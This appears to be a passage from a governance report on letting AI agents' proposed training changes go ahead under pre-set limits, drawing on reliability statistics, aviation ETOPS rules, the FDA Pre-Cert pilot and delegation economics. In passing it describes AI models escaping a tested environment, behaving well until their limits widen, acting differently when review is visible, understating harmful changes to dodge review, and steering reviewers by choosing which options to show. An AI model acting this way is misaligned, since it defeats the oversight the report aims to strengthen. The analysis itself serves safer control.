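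The limit on outside effects has to come from the system around the model. *MMLA* recommends letting a new version propose actions while a separate, independently governed program decides which to carry out. A laboratory can also make some irreversible actions reversible. If "deleting" a file only moves it to a folder that keeps it for 30 days, the user can recover it, as long as detection and rollback together take less than 30 days. The laboratory can also hold emails in an outbox for an hour, although this helps only with mistakes found within that hour. To stop bad behavior from spreading to other models, it can keep a new version's output out of all training data until the version's trial is over, and record which version wrote each example.

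OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company had tested, so a limit that exists on paper may not hold in practice. The stronger the model, the more the laboratory should assume that the model could get past the limit, and the less the laboratory should treat rollback as a reason to relax its other checks.

The table applies the tests to four changes at the invented laboratory.

| Change | Rollback | Detection | Outside effects | Reversible? |
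|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on vetted spreadsheets, released to 1% of users | Rehearsed, takes a day | Six days for wrong formulas | Deleted files recoverable for 30 days | Yes, for the harms the laboratory can detect |
| Permission to send email outside the company | Takes a minute | Unknown | Nobody can recall a sent email | No |
| Fine-tune whose output trains the next model | Rehearsed for this model only | Unknown for hidden traits | The next model may keep the trait | Not until the output is kept out of training |
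| Reinforcement learning on a live network | The laboratory can delete the model | Depends on the monitoring | No firm limit | No |

The email permission is the easiest of the four to withdraw, but its effects are among the hardest to undo. If a change fails one of the tests, the laboratory can still pre-approve it, but needs evidence as strong as if no rollback existed. The same goes for the exclusions already in the draft envelope, such as changes to the monitoring, because a laboratory that can't see a problem won't know to roll back.

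## Widening the limits after a safe record

After a few weeks of pre-approved changes without trouble, somebody at the invented laboratory will suggest letting its agents do more. For example, the draft envelope lets a fine-tune change a data source's share by up to five percentage points, and an engineer might propose raising the limit to ten because nothing has gone wrong so far. The strength of this argument depends on how many changes the agents have made, how similar the new changes would be to the old ones, and whether anyone would have noticed a fault.

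### What a clean record proves

Suppose every change has the same probability *p* of containing a serious fault, and faults occur independently. The chance that *n* changes in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n* the solution is about 3/*n*, the same bound that applied to 3,000 clean test answers.

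| Clean changes | Time at 340 a week | Upper bound on the fault rate | Serious faults a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Under a week | 1% | 3.4 |
| 3,400 | 10 weeks | 0.09% | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 88 weeks | 0.01% | 0.03 |

After 300 clean changes, the laboratory still can't rule out three or four serious faults a week. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean changes, which take 88 weeks. If it replaces the proposing model every ten weeks, no model accumulates more than 3,400 changes. The laboratory then can't show that any model's rate is below about 0.09%, or roughly one serious fault every three weeks, even if the true rate is far lower.

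A careless proposer can also get a clean run by luck. If 1% of its changes are faulty, it has only a 5% chance of making its first 300 changes without a fault. But if the laboratory restarts the count after every fault, the same proposer will reach 300 in a row after an average of about 1,940 changes, in less than six weeks. The laboratory should therefore judge a proposer's whole record, including the faults. With one fault in *n* changes, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 4.7/*n*, so a proposer with one fault needs about 474 changes, rather than 300, to support the claim that its fault rate is at most 1%.

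### What reliability engineers concluded about software

Engineers have long faced this problem with software whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli concluded that establishing such software's reliability statistically would take an impractical amount of testing. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, for example, would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one copy running. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as engineers find and fix faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing.

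*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that critical software often has to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of dependability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

A modest level of confidence may be enough for a small fine-tune that the laboratory can undo. At that level, the laboratory could show a fault rate below one in 1,000 in about nine weeks. But when a single fault would be disastrous, as with a change to an agent's access to a sensitive network, a clean record of any realistic length is too short.

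Later work treats the remaining doubt explicitly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert's claim about a probability together with the expert's confidence in that claim. They expect expert judgment to remain important because some uncertainty is inevitable. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that no more than one change in 10,000 is faulty, and has no idea what the rate is otherwise. In the worst case every change is then faulty, so the chance of a fault in the next change could be as high as

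0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.01%

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so making the claim stricter would hardly help. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it allows for a proposer that always fails, which even a short clean record would rule out. That assumption becomes plausible when the record might concern a different proposer or different work.

### How an AI model's record can mislead

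A laboratory that replaces its proposing model can't assume the new model will match the old one's record, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

The work also changes while the record builds up. Anthropic reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. We can learn little about the few longest tasks from an average over all of them. If 3,390 of a model's 3,400 clean changes were easy and ten were hard, the upper bound on the failure rate for hard changes is about 26%. CrowdStrike's four trouble-free updates were similarly misleading because none of them used the input that later crashed customers' computers.

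A clean record may also contain faults that nobody noticed. If people notice only a share *q* of serious faults, the bound rises to 3/(*qn*). With *q* at 0.3, 300 apparently clean changes are compatible with a fault rate as high as 3.3%. For some faults, such as a hidden trait in training data, *q* might be close to zero, and more clean changes would then provide almost no evidence that those faults are rare.

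The hardest case is a model that behaves well only until its limits widen. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 89% chance that the model is reliable (assumed, for simplicity, to mean that it never makes a fault), a 10% chance that it is careless and makes a fault in 1% of its changes, and a 1% chance that it is waiting for wider limits. A reliable or waiting model would be certain to make 300 changes without a fault, while a careless one would have a 5% chance of doing so. After 300 faultless changes, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the model is careless at about 0.5%, but the chance that it is waiting rises slightly, to 1.1%.

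The model could behave this way without a secret plan, because training might have taught it to take care when it sees signs of review and to finish tasks quickly when it doesn't. A laboratory can test for this difference by removing the signs of review while a person still checks every change before it takes effect, although a capable model might notice the hidden review.

### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

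Aviation regulators have widened a limit step by step, based on a measured safety record. A US airline's twin-engine aircraft must normally stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, flying on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits longer distances under a programme called ETOPS (extended operations). According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency first allowed 75 minutes, in the Caribbean in 1977, then up to 120 minutes from 1985 and 180 from 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes on some North Pacific flights, and the 2007 rule permitted even longer diversions.

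The FAA approves each aircraft-engine combination separately from the airline. Under the standard route in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requirements, the combination needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, though the FAA can accept fewer. Its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months must also be low enough for the diversion time.

| Longest permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
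|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

For 120 minutes, a manufacturer whose rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 must also list corrective actions that would lower it to 0.02. The threshold was still in force in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces federal regulations. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, an airline normally needed 12 months' experience with the combination before flying 120-minute routes, and 12 months at that level before moving to 180-minute routes.

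Engine shutdowns are common enough to count, hard to miss and rarely disastrous, so engineers can use the record of them to estimate the chance of an accident too rare to measure directly. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of two engines stops during an eight-hour flight is about 0.032%. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is about 0.006%. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 50 million. To show that directly, an airline would need more than 150 million flights without a double shutdown.

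But engines don't always fail independently. In 2001 a twin-engine aircraft landed without power at an airport in the eastern Atlantic after its crew failed to notice a fuel leak. The FAA's rule now requires new ETOPS designs to alert the crew to low fuel while there is still enough to divert safely, because even reliable engines stop when the fuel runs out.

A laboratory could likewise count near misses, such as harmful changes that the agent proposing them classified as within the approved limits but a later check stopped. It would learn more from these than from waiting for a disaster, provided its checks don't all miss the same faults. The comparison with aircraft engines is weaker for the new permission itself, because an engine does much the same job three hours from an airport as one hour away, while an agent with wider limits may be doing a kind of work it has never done before.

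Aircraft makers can also get approval without a service record. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route called early ETOPS, which relies on demanding ground and flight tests and on evidence that the new aircraft avoids the faults of earlier designs. Afterwards the manufacturer has to track and fix problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. A mixed route requires most of the same tests and only 15,000 engine-hours of service. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that much service would produce an average of 0.3 shutdowns, so most of the evidence comes from the tests. A laboratory that replaces its models every ten weeks also has little time to build a service record, but it has no tests that are as well proven.

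### The FDA's attempt to approve companies on their record

The FDA explored a broader use of past performance in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017. It wanted to find out whether a company with a strong "culture of quality and organizational excellence" could be given a shorter review of its medical software. FDA staff assessed how companies developed, tested and maintained software, and collected 250 possible performance measures, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks.

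The pilot ended in September 2022, and the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law. The agency couldn't require companies to supply the extra information. The pilot had only nine participants, partly because asking ten or more for identical information would have triggered another federal approval process. The FDA also limited formal use of the approach to one route to market, so few devices were available for the trial. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority, and felt vindicated by the outcome.

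The pilot therefore never properly tested whether companies with good records make safer devices. All the devices involved still went through ordinary review. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers of individual devices who received a short summary of a company's appraisal had more questions after reading it than before.

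The FDA did draw one conclusion from the pilot that matters for AI laboratories: appraising a company could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company that tests carefully and fixes faults quickly can still build an alarm that misses unstable patients. The FDA found the specific reviews especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed more work to identify when the appraisal alone would be enough.

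As the FDA suggested, a company with a good record could reasonably skip explaining its general procedures in every application. Similarly, a laboratory could check an agent's paperwork less often if the agent has always kept complete records. But complete records are no reason to assume that the next reinforcement-learning run will produce a safe model.

### How users of coding agents widen their own limits

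Many developers already give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. New Claude Code users let every action go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is probably because new users check actions beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

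Anthropic's study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes users' shift away from manual approval as a steady accumulation of trust. It cautions that manual approval is the default, so some users may be changing the settings to suit a preference they always had. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the tool long before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

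A user who has seen no serious fault in 750 sessions can only rule out a rate above 0.4% per session. At 20 sessions a week, there could still be about four serious faults a year. That may be acceptable for a personal project with good backups, but the user might apply the same setting to a company's live database.

Independent data on interruptions differs somewhat. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, finds that users interrupt 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, with no clear change over time. They push back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent has finished, which is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

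METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cites this estimate to argue that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. At that success rate, a developer might be happy to let an agent attempt such a task but still want to see the result before using it.

Software could soon widen these limits by itself. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that decides when to ask for help by learning from the user's past approvals, rejections and corrections. Its developers haven't yet tested it in a user study. The danger is that it would treat careless approvals as evidence of trust. Most of the testers in Anthropic's August study approved a clearly dangerous command, and a system that learned from those approvals would stop asking about such commands.

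Developers say they want more than a good record before they give agents more autonomy. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 66% of the answers on this subject mentioned reliable work. In 59%, developers asked for an agent whose powers have limits, whose actions people can see, or whose mistakes people can reverse. A laboratory can provide all three before an agent has any record.

### Rules for widening and narrowing

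A laboratory should widen one limit at a time. If it doubles the permitted change in the data mix and adds a new tool in the same week, a later fault could come from either change or from the two together. It should also compare each proposed limit with the one a reviewer first approved, since four doublings would turn a five-point limit into an 80-point one.

The evidence should come from the harder class of changes that the laboratory wants to pre-approve. Before raising the data limit to ten points, the laboratory can have agents classify changes of between five and ten points as if the new limit applied, while a person still reviews each change before it takes effect. The reviewer shouldn't see the agent's answer first. If the agents propose 50 such changes a week, the laboratory would need six weeks to collect 300. Review would take 12.5 hours a week, which just fits into the reviewers'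 14 spare hours. If the reviewers found no faults in the 300 changes and missed none, the fault rate would probably be below 1%.

A model that lasts ten weeks would then have four weeks left to use the wider limit, saving about 50 hours of review. Serious faults could still occur as often as once every two weeks, so this small saving is worthwhile only if the laboratory can quickly detect and reverse them. At ten large changes a week, collecting 300 would take 30 weeks, three times as long as the model stays in use. No proposing model could therefore earn pre-approval for pretraining runs or public releases through its record alone.

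Limits should narrow automatically, without a meeting. Claude Code already does this on a small scale when it returns to manual approval after its actions are repeatedly blocked. The table lists suggested triggers for the invented laboratory.

| Event | Immediate effect | Condition for widening again |
|---|---|---|
| A serious fault | The limit involved returns to its previous value | A reviewer knows the cause and has tested the correction |
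| Too many near misses in the past month | No further widening, and more checks | The rate falls below a level set in advance |
| A new proposing model | The new model starts with the original limits | Planted cases and a record of its own |
| A change to the tests or the classifying model | Limits that rely on them return to their original values | The new version passes the same planted cases |

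A single fault after 3,400 changes raises the upper bound on the fault rate only from about 0.09% to 0.14%. The reason to narrow the limit is that the fault's cause may soon produce another. The FAA doesn't revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high engine-shutdown rate, since one shutdown in a fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft can push the rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit, and keep it there for a year. It first requires an investigation and corrective action, but it can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw approval if it finds a systemic problem. A laboratory can narrow a limit first and investigate afterwards, because it mostly loses time if the limit stays narrower for a week, whereas an airline that loses a route can lose a large part of its business.

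When a new model arrives, the old one can keep proposing changes under the wider limits while the new one builds its record. Aircraft rules allow some evidence to carry over. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, a manufacturer that puts a new type of engine on an aircraft approved through early ETOPS can get permission to track every problem with the new engine installation, but problems elsewhere only in systems that changed. A laboratory could similarly keep its evidence about the sandbox and the release system, but not about parts of a retrained model, because nobody can say which behaviours the training didn't change.

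Automatic narrowing also gives people a reason to hide faults. When the FAA proposed its shutdown limits, many commenters asked it to count fewer events or soften the consequences of a high rate. Some of the objections were reasonable, but a laboratory's staff would feel the same pressure if one report could lead to a week of extra reviews for them. The laboratory should define a serious fault before the trial begins and have someone outside the team that benefits from wider limits count the faults.

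## Where human judgment moves, and when pre-approval is the better choice

Under pre-approval, people write limits and decide when to widen them or narrow them again, which they rarely have to do under case-by-case approval. The table shows where people would make decisions at the invented laboratory.

| Stage | Case-by-case approval | Pre-approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone proposes a change | People set general policy | People write the limits and exclusions |
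| When an agent proposes a change | A reviewer decides on all 400 a week | A reviewer decides on the 60 larger changes and any small ones outside the envelope |
| After a change goes into use | People investigate problems | People also check a sample and examine the week's changes together |
| At intervals | Nothing needs renewing | People renew, widen or narrow the limits |

The reviewers would still spend most of their time on individual decisions, because the 60 larger changes take 130 of their 150 hours a week.

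### Deciding before the cases are known

People who write limits in advance have time to consult experts and ask a colleague to look for loopholes, and they can finish before any team has weeks of work depending on the answer. Written limits also settle some disagreements in advance. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents and agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Under case-by-case approval, whether a borderline change goes ahead may therefore depend on who reviews it.

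The people who write the limits for pre-approval haven't seen the changes those limits will allow. A reviewer's mistake affects one change, but a loophole in the limits can keep letting changes through until somebody finds it. If 1% of the small changes went through a loophole, that would be about 34 in ten weeks.

People may also judge exceptions badly. In the experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which simulated a day of agent actions, participants who had written policies approved 66.8% of the overstepping actions that came up for their approval, compared with 40.3% for participants who reviewed every action. The policy writers may have assumed that their rules had already stopped anything dangerous. However, they saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them, so the result doesn't show that writing rules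 made them careless.

Reviewers could lose practice too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to maintain oversight skills. Each week, the laboratory's reviewers could read ten ordinary small changes before they go into use. This would take two and a half hours and help the reviewers understand the changes they write limits for.

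### Frequent and similar cases

Legal scholars have long compared deciding in advance with deciding case by case. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers set it before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what "reasonable" means. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is the better choice when cases are frequent and alike.

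Case-by-case approval isn't quite a standard in this sense, since the reviewer decides before anyone acts, but the comparison of costs carries over. Writing limits saves time if

*F* < *n* × (*c* − *a*)

where *F* is the time it takes to write the limits, *n* is the number of changes they will cover, *c* is the time to review one change individually, and *a* is the average time people spend on a pre-approved change, including checks.

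Suppose the draft envelope takes 200 hours to write and test. Reviewing a small change takes 15 minutes, while sampling and false alarms take about one minute per pre-approved change. The time saved equals those 200 hours after about 860 changes, or two and a half weeks.

Large changes, such as a pretraining run, access to a sensitive network and a public release, have little in common. If they were alike, setting limits for them in advance would save time just as quickly, because each takes eight hours to review and 25 reviews would take the 200 hours needed to set the limits. But if each kind needed its own limits and came up once a week, it would take 25 weeks to recover that time, and by then the laboratory would have replaced its proposing model twice.

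The formula counts only hours. The limits will also permit some harmful changes and exclude some harmless ones, and the laboratory has to weigh those errors separately. Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. Case-by-case approval isn't necessarily more careful, because a reviewer can apply one crude test to every change, while an envelope can be long and precise.

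### A reviewer who signs without deciding

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project, and the superior can investigate before choosing. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the expected value to the superior is

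*V* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Here *E* is the chance that the superior learns enough to choose well, *e* is the same chance for the subordinate, *B* is the value of the superior's best project, and *α* is the fraction of that value the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite. An informed superior picks the best project, while an uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate suggests.

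If *B* is 100, *e* is 0.9, *α* is 0.7 and a busy reviewer has an *E* of 0.2, the expected value is about 70. The reviewer signs every approval but has real authority over only a fifth of the decisions. If the reviewer had enough time to raise *E* to 0.6, that share would rise to three fifths and the expected value to about 85.

Aghion and Tirole show that superiors lose real authority when they oversee too many subordinates or must decide urgently. The number of subordinates also matters when they are AI agents, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for establishing how many agents an expert can reliably oversee. A person can also lose real authority when someone else chooses what information they see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that an AI system can steer a decision by selecting which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs. If an agent trains ten versions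 of an update and shows the reviewer one, it has already made much of the decision.

In the basic model, it is sensible to approve a proposal without understanding it, because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off. An AI laboratory can't assume that. Let *p* be the share of changes that are harmful, *h* the damage from a harmful one and *g* the benefit of a good one. Approving changes unread is worthwhile only if

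*ph* < (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose 0.25% of the laboratory's small changes and 5% of its larger ones are harmful. Approving small changes without reading them then makes sense if the harm from a harmful change is less than 399 times the benefit of a good one. For larger changes, the limit is 19 times. A reviewer with no time to read a larger change should therefore often refuse it, but people who approve out of habit will approve it anyway.

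The model also covers an arrangement like notify and proceed, in which the subordinate acts first and the superior can reverse the decision at a cost. A rational superior then accepts any loss smaller than the cost of reversing the decision. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if a laboratory accepted every such loss, the drift would accumulate.

One of the main arguments for delegation in the model is weaker for AI. Human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they know nobody will overrule them, but an AI agent's effort depends mostly on its training and the computing power it gets. Delegating to AI may still affect people's effort. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers have less incentive to gather information when an AI often makes the decision. An organisation may then do better by leaving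 the decision to people, even if the AI predicts more accurately.

### The best limits for a biased agent

Economists have also asked how much freedom a superior should give an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the standard case, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1984. The best decision for the superior could be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and only the agent knows this number. The agent always prefers a decision that is higher by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. The superior's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the best one.

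Suppose a laboratory is deciding how much spreadsheet data to use, on a scale from 0 (the least anyone would consider) to 1 (the most). Training has left the agent with a bias of 0.2 toward using more. If the laboratory lets the agent choose freely, the agent always overshoots by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. If the laboratory ignores the agent and always uses 0.5, the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

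A ceiling does better than either. With a ceiling of 0.8, the agent still overshoots by 0.2 whenever the best amount is below 0.6. Above that, it has to settle for 0.8, which is exactly the average of the remaining possibilities. The expected loss is

0.6 × 0.2² + ∫ (0.8 − *t*)² d*t* ≈ 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029

with the integral running from 0.6 to 1. In general, the best ceiling is 1 − *b*, which gives a loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3. As the bias grows, the permitted range shrinks, and at a bias of 0.5 the laboratory does no better than if it made a fixed decision itself.

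Subtracting 0.2 from every request wouldn't correct the bias if training rewarded the agent for getting the amount it preferred. The agent would learn to ask for 0.4 too much. With a ceiling set in advance, the reviewer doesn't have to believe what the agent reports.

Case-by-case review can still produce a smaller loss than the ceiling if reviewers work out the best amount in enough cases. If they do this in a share *E* of cases and approve the agent's request in the rest, the loss is 0.04 × (1 − *E*), which is lower than the ceiling's when *E* is above about 27%. Reviewers who also enforced the ceiling would reduce the loss further, so a laboratory with enough reviewers can combine the two methods.

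Anesi and Seidmann show that when only a few situations are possible, the best limits can forbid some options in the middle of the range. For example, courts tell juries to convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, which discourages compromise when the evidence for a serious charge is unclear. A laboratory could similarly permit two well-tested data mixes but no mix between them.

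### Why good limits forbid some good changes

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) studies a superior who can check the project an agent chooses but can't see the alternatives. It shows that the superior should forbid some good projects in the hope that the agent will choose a better one.

Suppose the agent has two possible updates and picks the permitted one that helps most with spreadsheets. The first has a spreadsheet gain worth 6 but makes the model less likely to ask before deleting files, a loss worth 2. The second has a gain worth 3 on spreadsheets and another 3 on asking. If the envelope permits any update with a net benefit, the agent picks the first, which has a total value of 4. If the envelope forbids any loss on asking, the agent has to pick the second, which has a total value of 6.

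The stricter limit does worse when the second update doesn't exist, because the laboratory then gets nothing instead of 4. If the first update is always available and the second is available with probability *p*, the stricter limit is better when 6*p* is more than 4, or *p* is above two thirds. Under the nuclear rule, operators can't offset a loss in one respect with a gain in another, and this is a further reason for that restriction. The reason applies best to an agent that can generate many alternatives.

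When an agent has to work to find projects, its superior may also want to permit some mildly harmful ones to encourage the search. An AI laboratory has less need to do this because it can pay for more computing power instead.

Armstrong and Vickers assume that the superior can verify the characteristics of the chosen project. A laboratory can verify a data mix or a test score, but it can't verify that a fine-tuned model has no hidden trait. Their result therefore supports firm limits on what the laboratory can measure, but gives no assurance about what it can't.

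### An agent whose bias nobody knows

The standard model assumes that the superior knows the agent's bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. When the bias is uncertain, the limits should be stricter. In the spreadsheet example, a bias that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 still averages 0.2, but the best ceiling falls from 0.80 to about 0.72, which is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. The ceiling is lower because the damage from a large bias outweighs the benefit of giving an unbiased agent more freedom.

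*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer can limit an AI's information and discretion to bound the harm if the AI turns out to be misaligned. It contrasts this approach with a 2024 model in which an AI with imperfect recall faces many tests, and a misaligned one either slips eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. A laboratory could try to meet those conditions by mixing planted cases with real ones and clearing the AI's memory between them. If the AI kept records of earlier tests, the imperfect-recall condition would fail, and the laboratory would have to rely more on limiting the AI's information and discretion.

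*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence comes in, instead of fixing it beforehand. New evidence would take effect sooner than it would under yearly or monthly renewal. But an inspector would find it harder to check a change against limits that move every day, and a misleading record could widen those limits before a person had looked at it.

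### The two schemes at the invented laboratory

The theory does not determine how many harmful changes each scheme would stop. At the assumed rates, the laboratory's agents propose 0.85 harmful small changes and three harmful larger ones a week. These figures include only changes that pass the automated tests, which the laboratory runs under both schemes.

If the five reviewers spend 22.5 minutes on each of the 400 changes and catch 20% of the harmful ones, they miss 3.08 a week. If the laboratory pre-approves the small changes, all 0.85 harmful ones among them go through, but the reviewers have time to examine the larger changes properly. If that lets them catch 60% of the harmful larger changes, they miss 1.2, and a total of 2.05 harmful changes go through each week.

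Both catch rates are assumptions, and the result depends on the ratio between them. Pre-approval comes out ahead if

*q*₂ / *q*₁ > (0.85 + 3) / 3 ≈ 1.28

where *q*₁ is the catch rate when reviewers read everything and *q*₂ is their rate on larger changes when they read only those. Starting from 20%, the rate would have to rise above about 26%. If extra time made no difference, pre-approval would miss 3.25 harmful changes a week and be the worse scheme.

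A laboratory can also spend its attention in other ways.

| Arrangement | Harmful changes missed per week |
|---|---|
| Review all 400 equally, catching 20% | 3.08 |
| Pre-approve the small changes, catching 60% of the larger ones | 2.05 |
| Review all 400 but spend only 5 minutes on each small one, catching 5% of the small and 55% of the larger | 2.16 |
| Add 65 reviewer hours a week and catch 60% of everything | 1.54 |
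| Slow the agents to 279 changes a week and catch 60% of everything | 1.07 |

Quickly approving small changes works almost as well as pre-approving them, so most of the benefit of pre-approval comes from spending more time on larger changes. But quick approval puts a person's name on 340 changes that nobody really examined, while under pre-approval the record accurately shows that nobody examined them.

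The last two arrangements are safer than pre-approval. Reviewing the small changes properly takes 167 hours for each harmful change stopped, compared with 72 hours for the larger changes. Whether the extra reviewers are worth hiring depends on how much harm a small change can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the work exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Slowing the agents means the laboratory loses 30% of its changes, most of them good, so the laboratory will be tempted to choose pre-approval for its speed and describe the choice as a safety measure.

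Checking one in twenty small changes afterwards hardly affects these totals. With a 60% catch rate, the laboratory would find one harmful small change about every 39 weeks this way. It would do better to use some of its spare hours on small changes that look unusual.

Misclassification can also remove the advantage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents' actions, in which some are forbidden, some are approved automatically and a person decides on the rest. It calls the classifier's accuracy critical. If a share *m* of the harmful larger changes passes as small and nobody catches them, the laboratory misses 2.05 + 1.8*m* harmful changes a week. This reaches 3.08 when *m* is about 57%. Honest mistakes would probably not push *m* that high if a second model checked each classification, but a proposer that understated harmful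 changes to avoid review might, particularly if the second model had the same blind spots.

The laboratory can measure the catch rates before choosing. It could plant 30 harmful larger changes among those reviewers read at the faster pace and 30 among those they read at the slower pace. If the assumed rates are right, reviewers would catch about six at the faster pace and 18 at the slower, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. Thirty of each would be far too few to distinguish 20% from 26%, so if the results were close, the laboratory would have no good evidence that pre-approval was safer.

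### When some harmful changes are much worse

The totals so far count every harmful change equally. If a harmful larger change does ten times as much damage as a harmful small one, pre-approval looks even better. With each harmful small change counted as one unit of damage, the weekly total is 24.7 units when reviewers read everything and 12.9 under pre-approval.

The result reverses if a harmful small change does, on average, more than about seven times as much damage as a harmful larger one. A few extreme cases can raise the average that far. Suppose a typical harmful change, small or larger, does one unit of damage, but one in 100 harmful small changes does 1,000 units, perhaps because it passes a hidden trait to every later model. Harmful small changes then average about 11 units, and the expected damage is 9.9 units a week with full review and 10.5 under pre-approval.

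Exclusions could restore pre-approval's advantage. If the laboratory excluded all the extreme changes and sent them to a reviewer who caught 60% of them, the expected damage under pre-approval would fall to about 5.4 units a week. But extreme changes would come up only about once in two years, so the laboratory couldn't learn from its own record which ones to exclude, and whoever wrote the limits would have to recognise the danger in advance.
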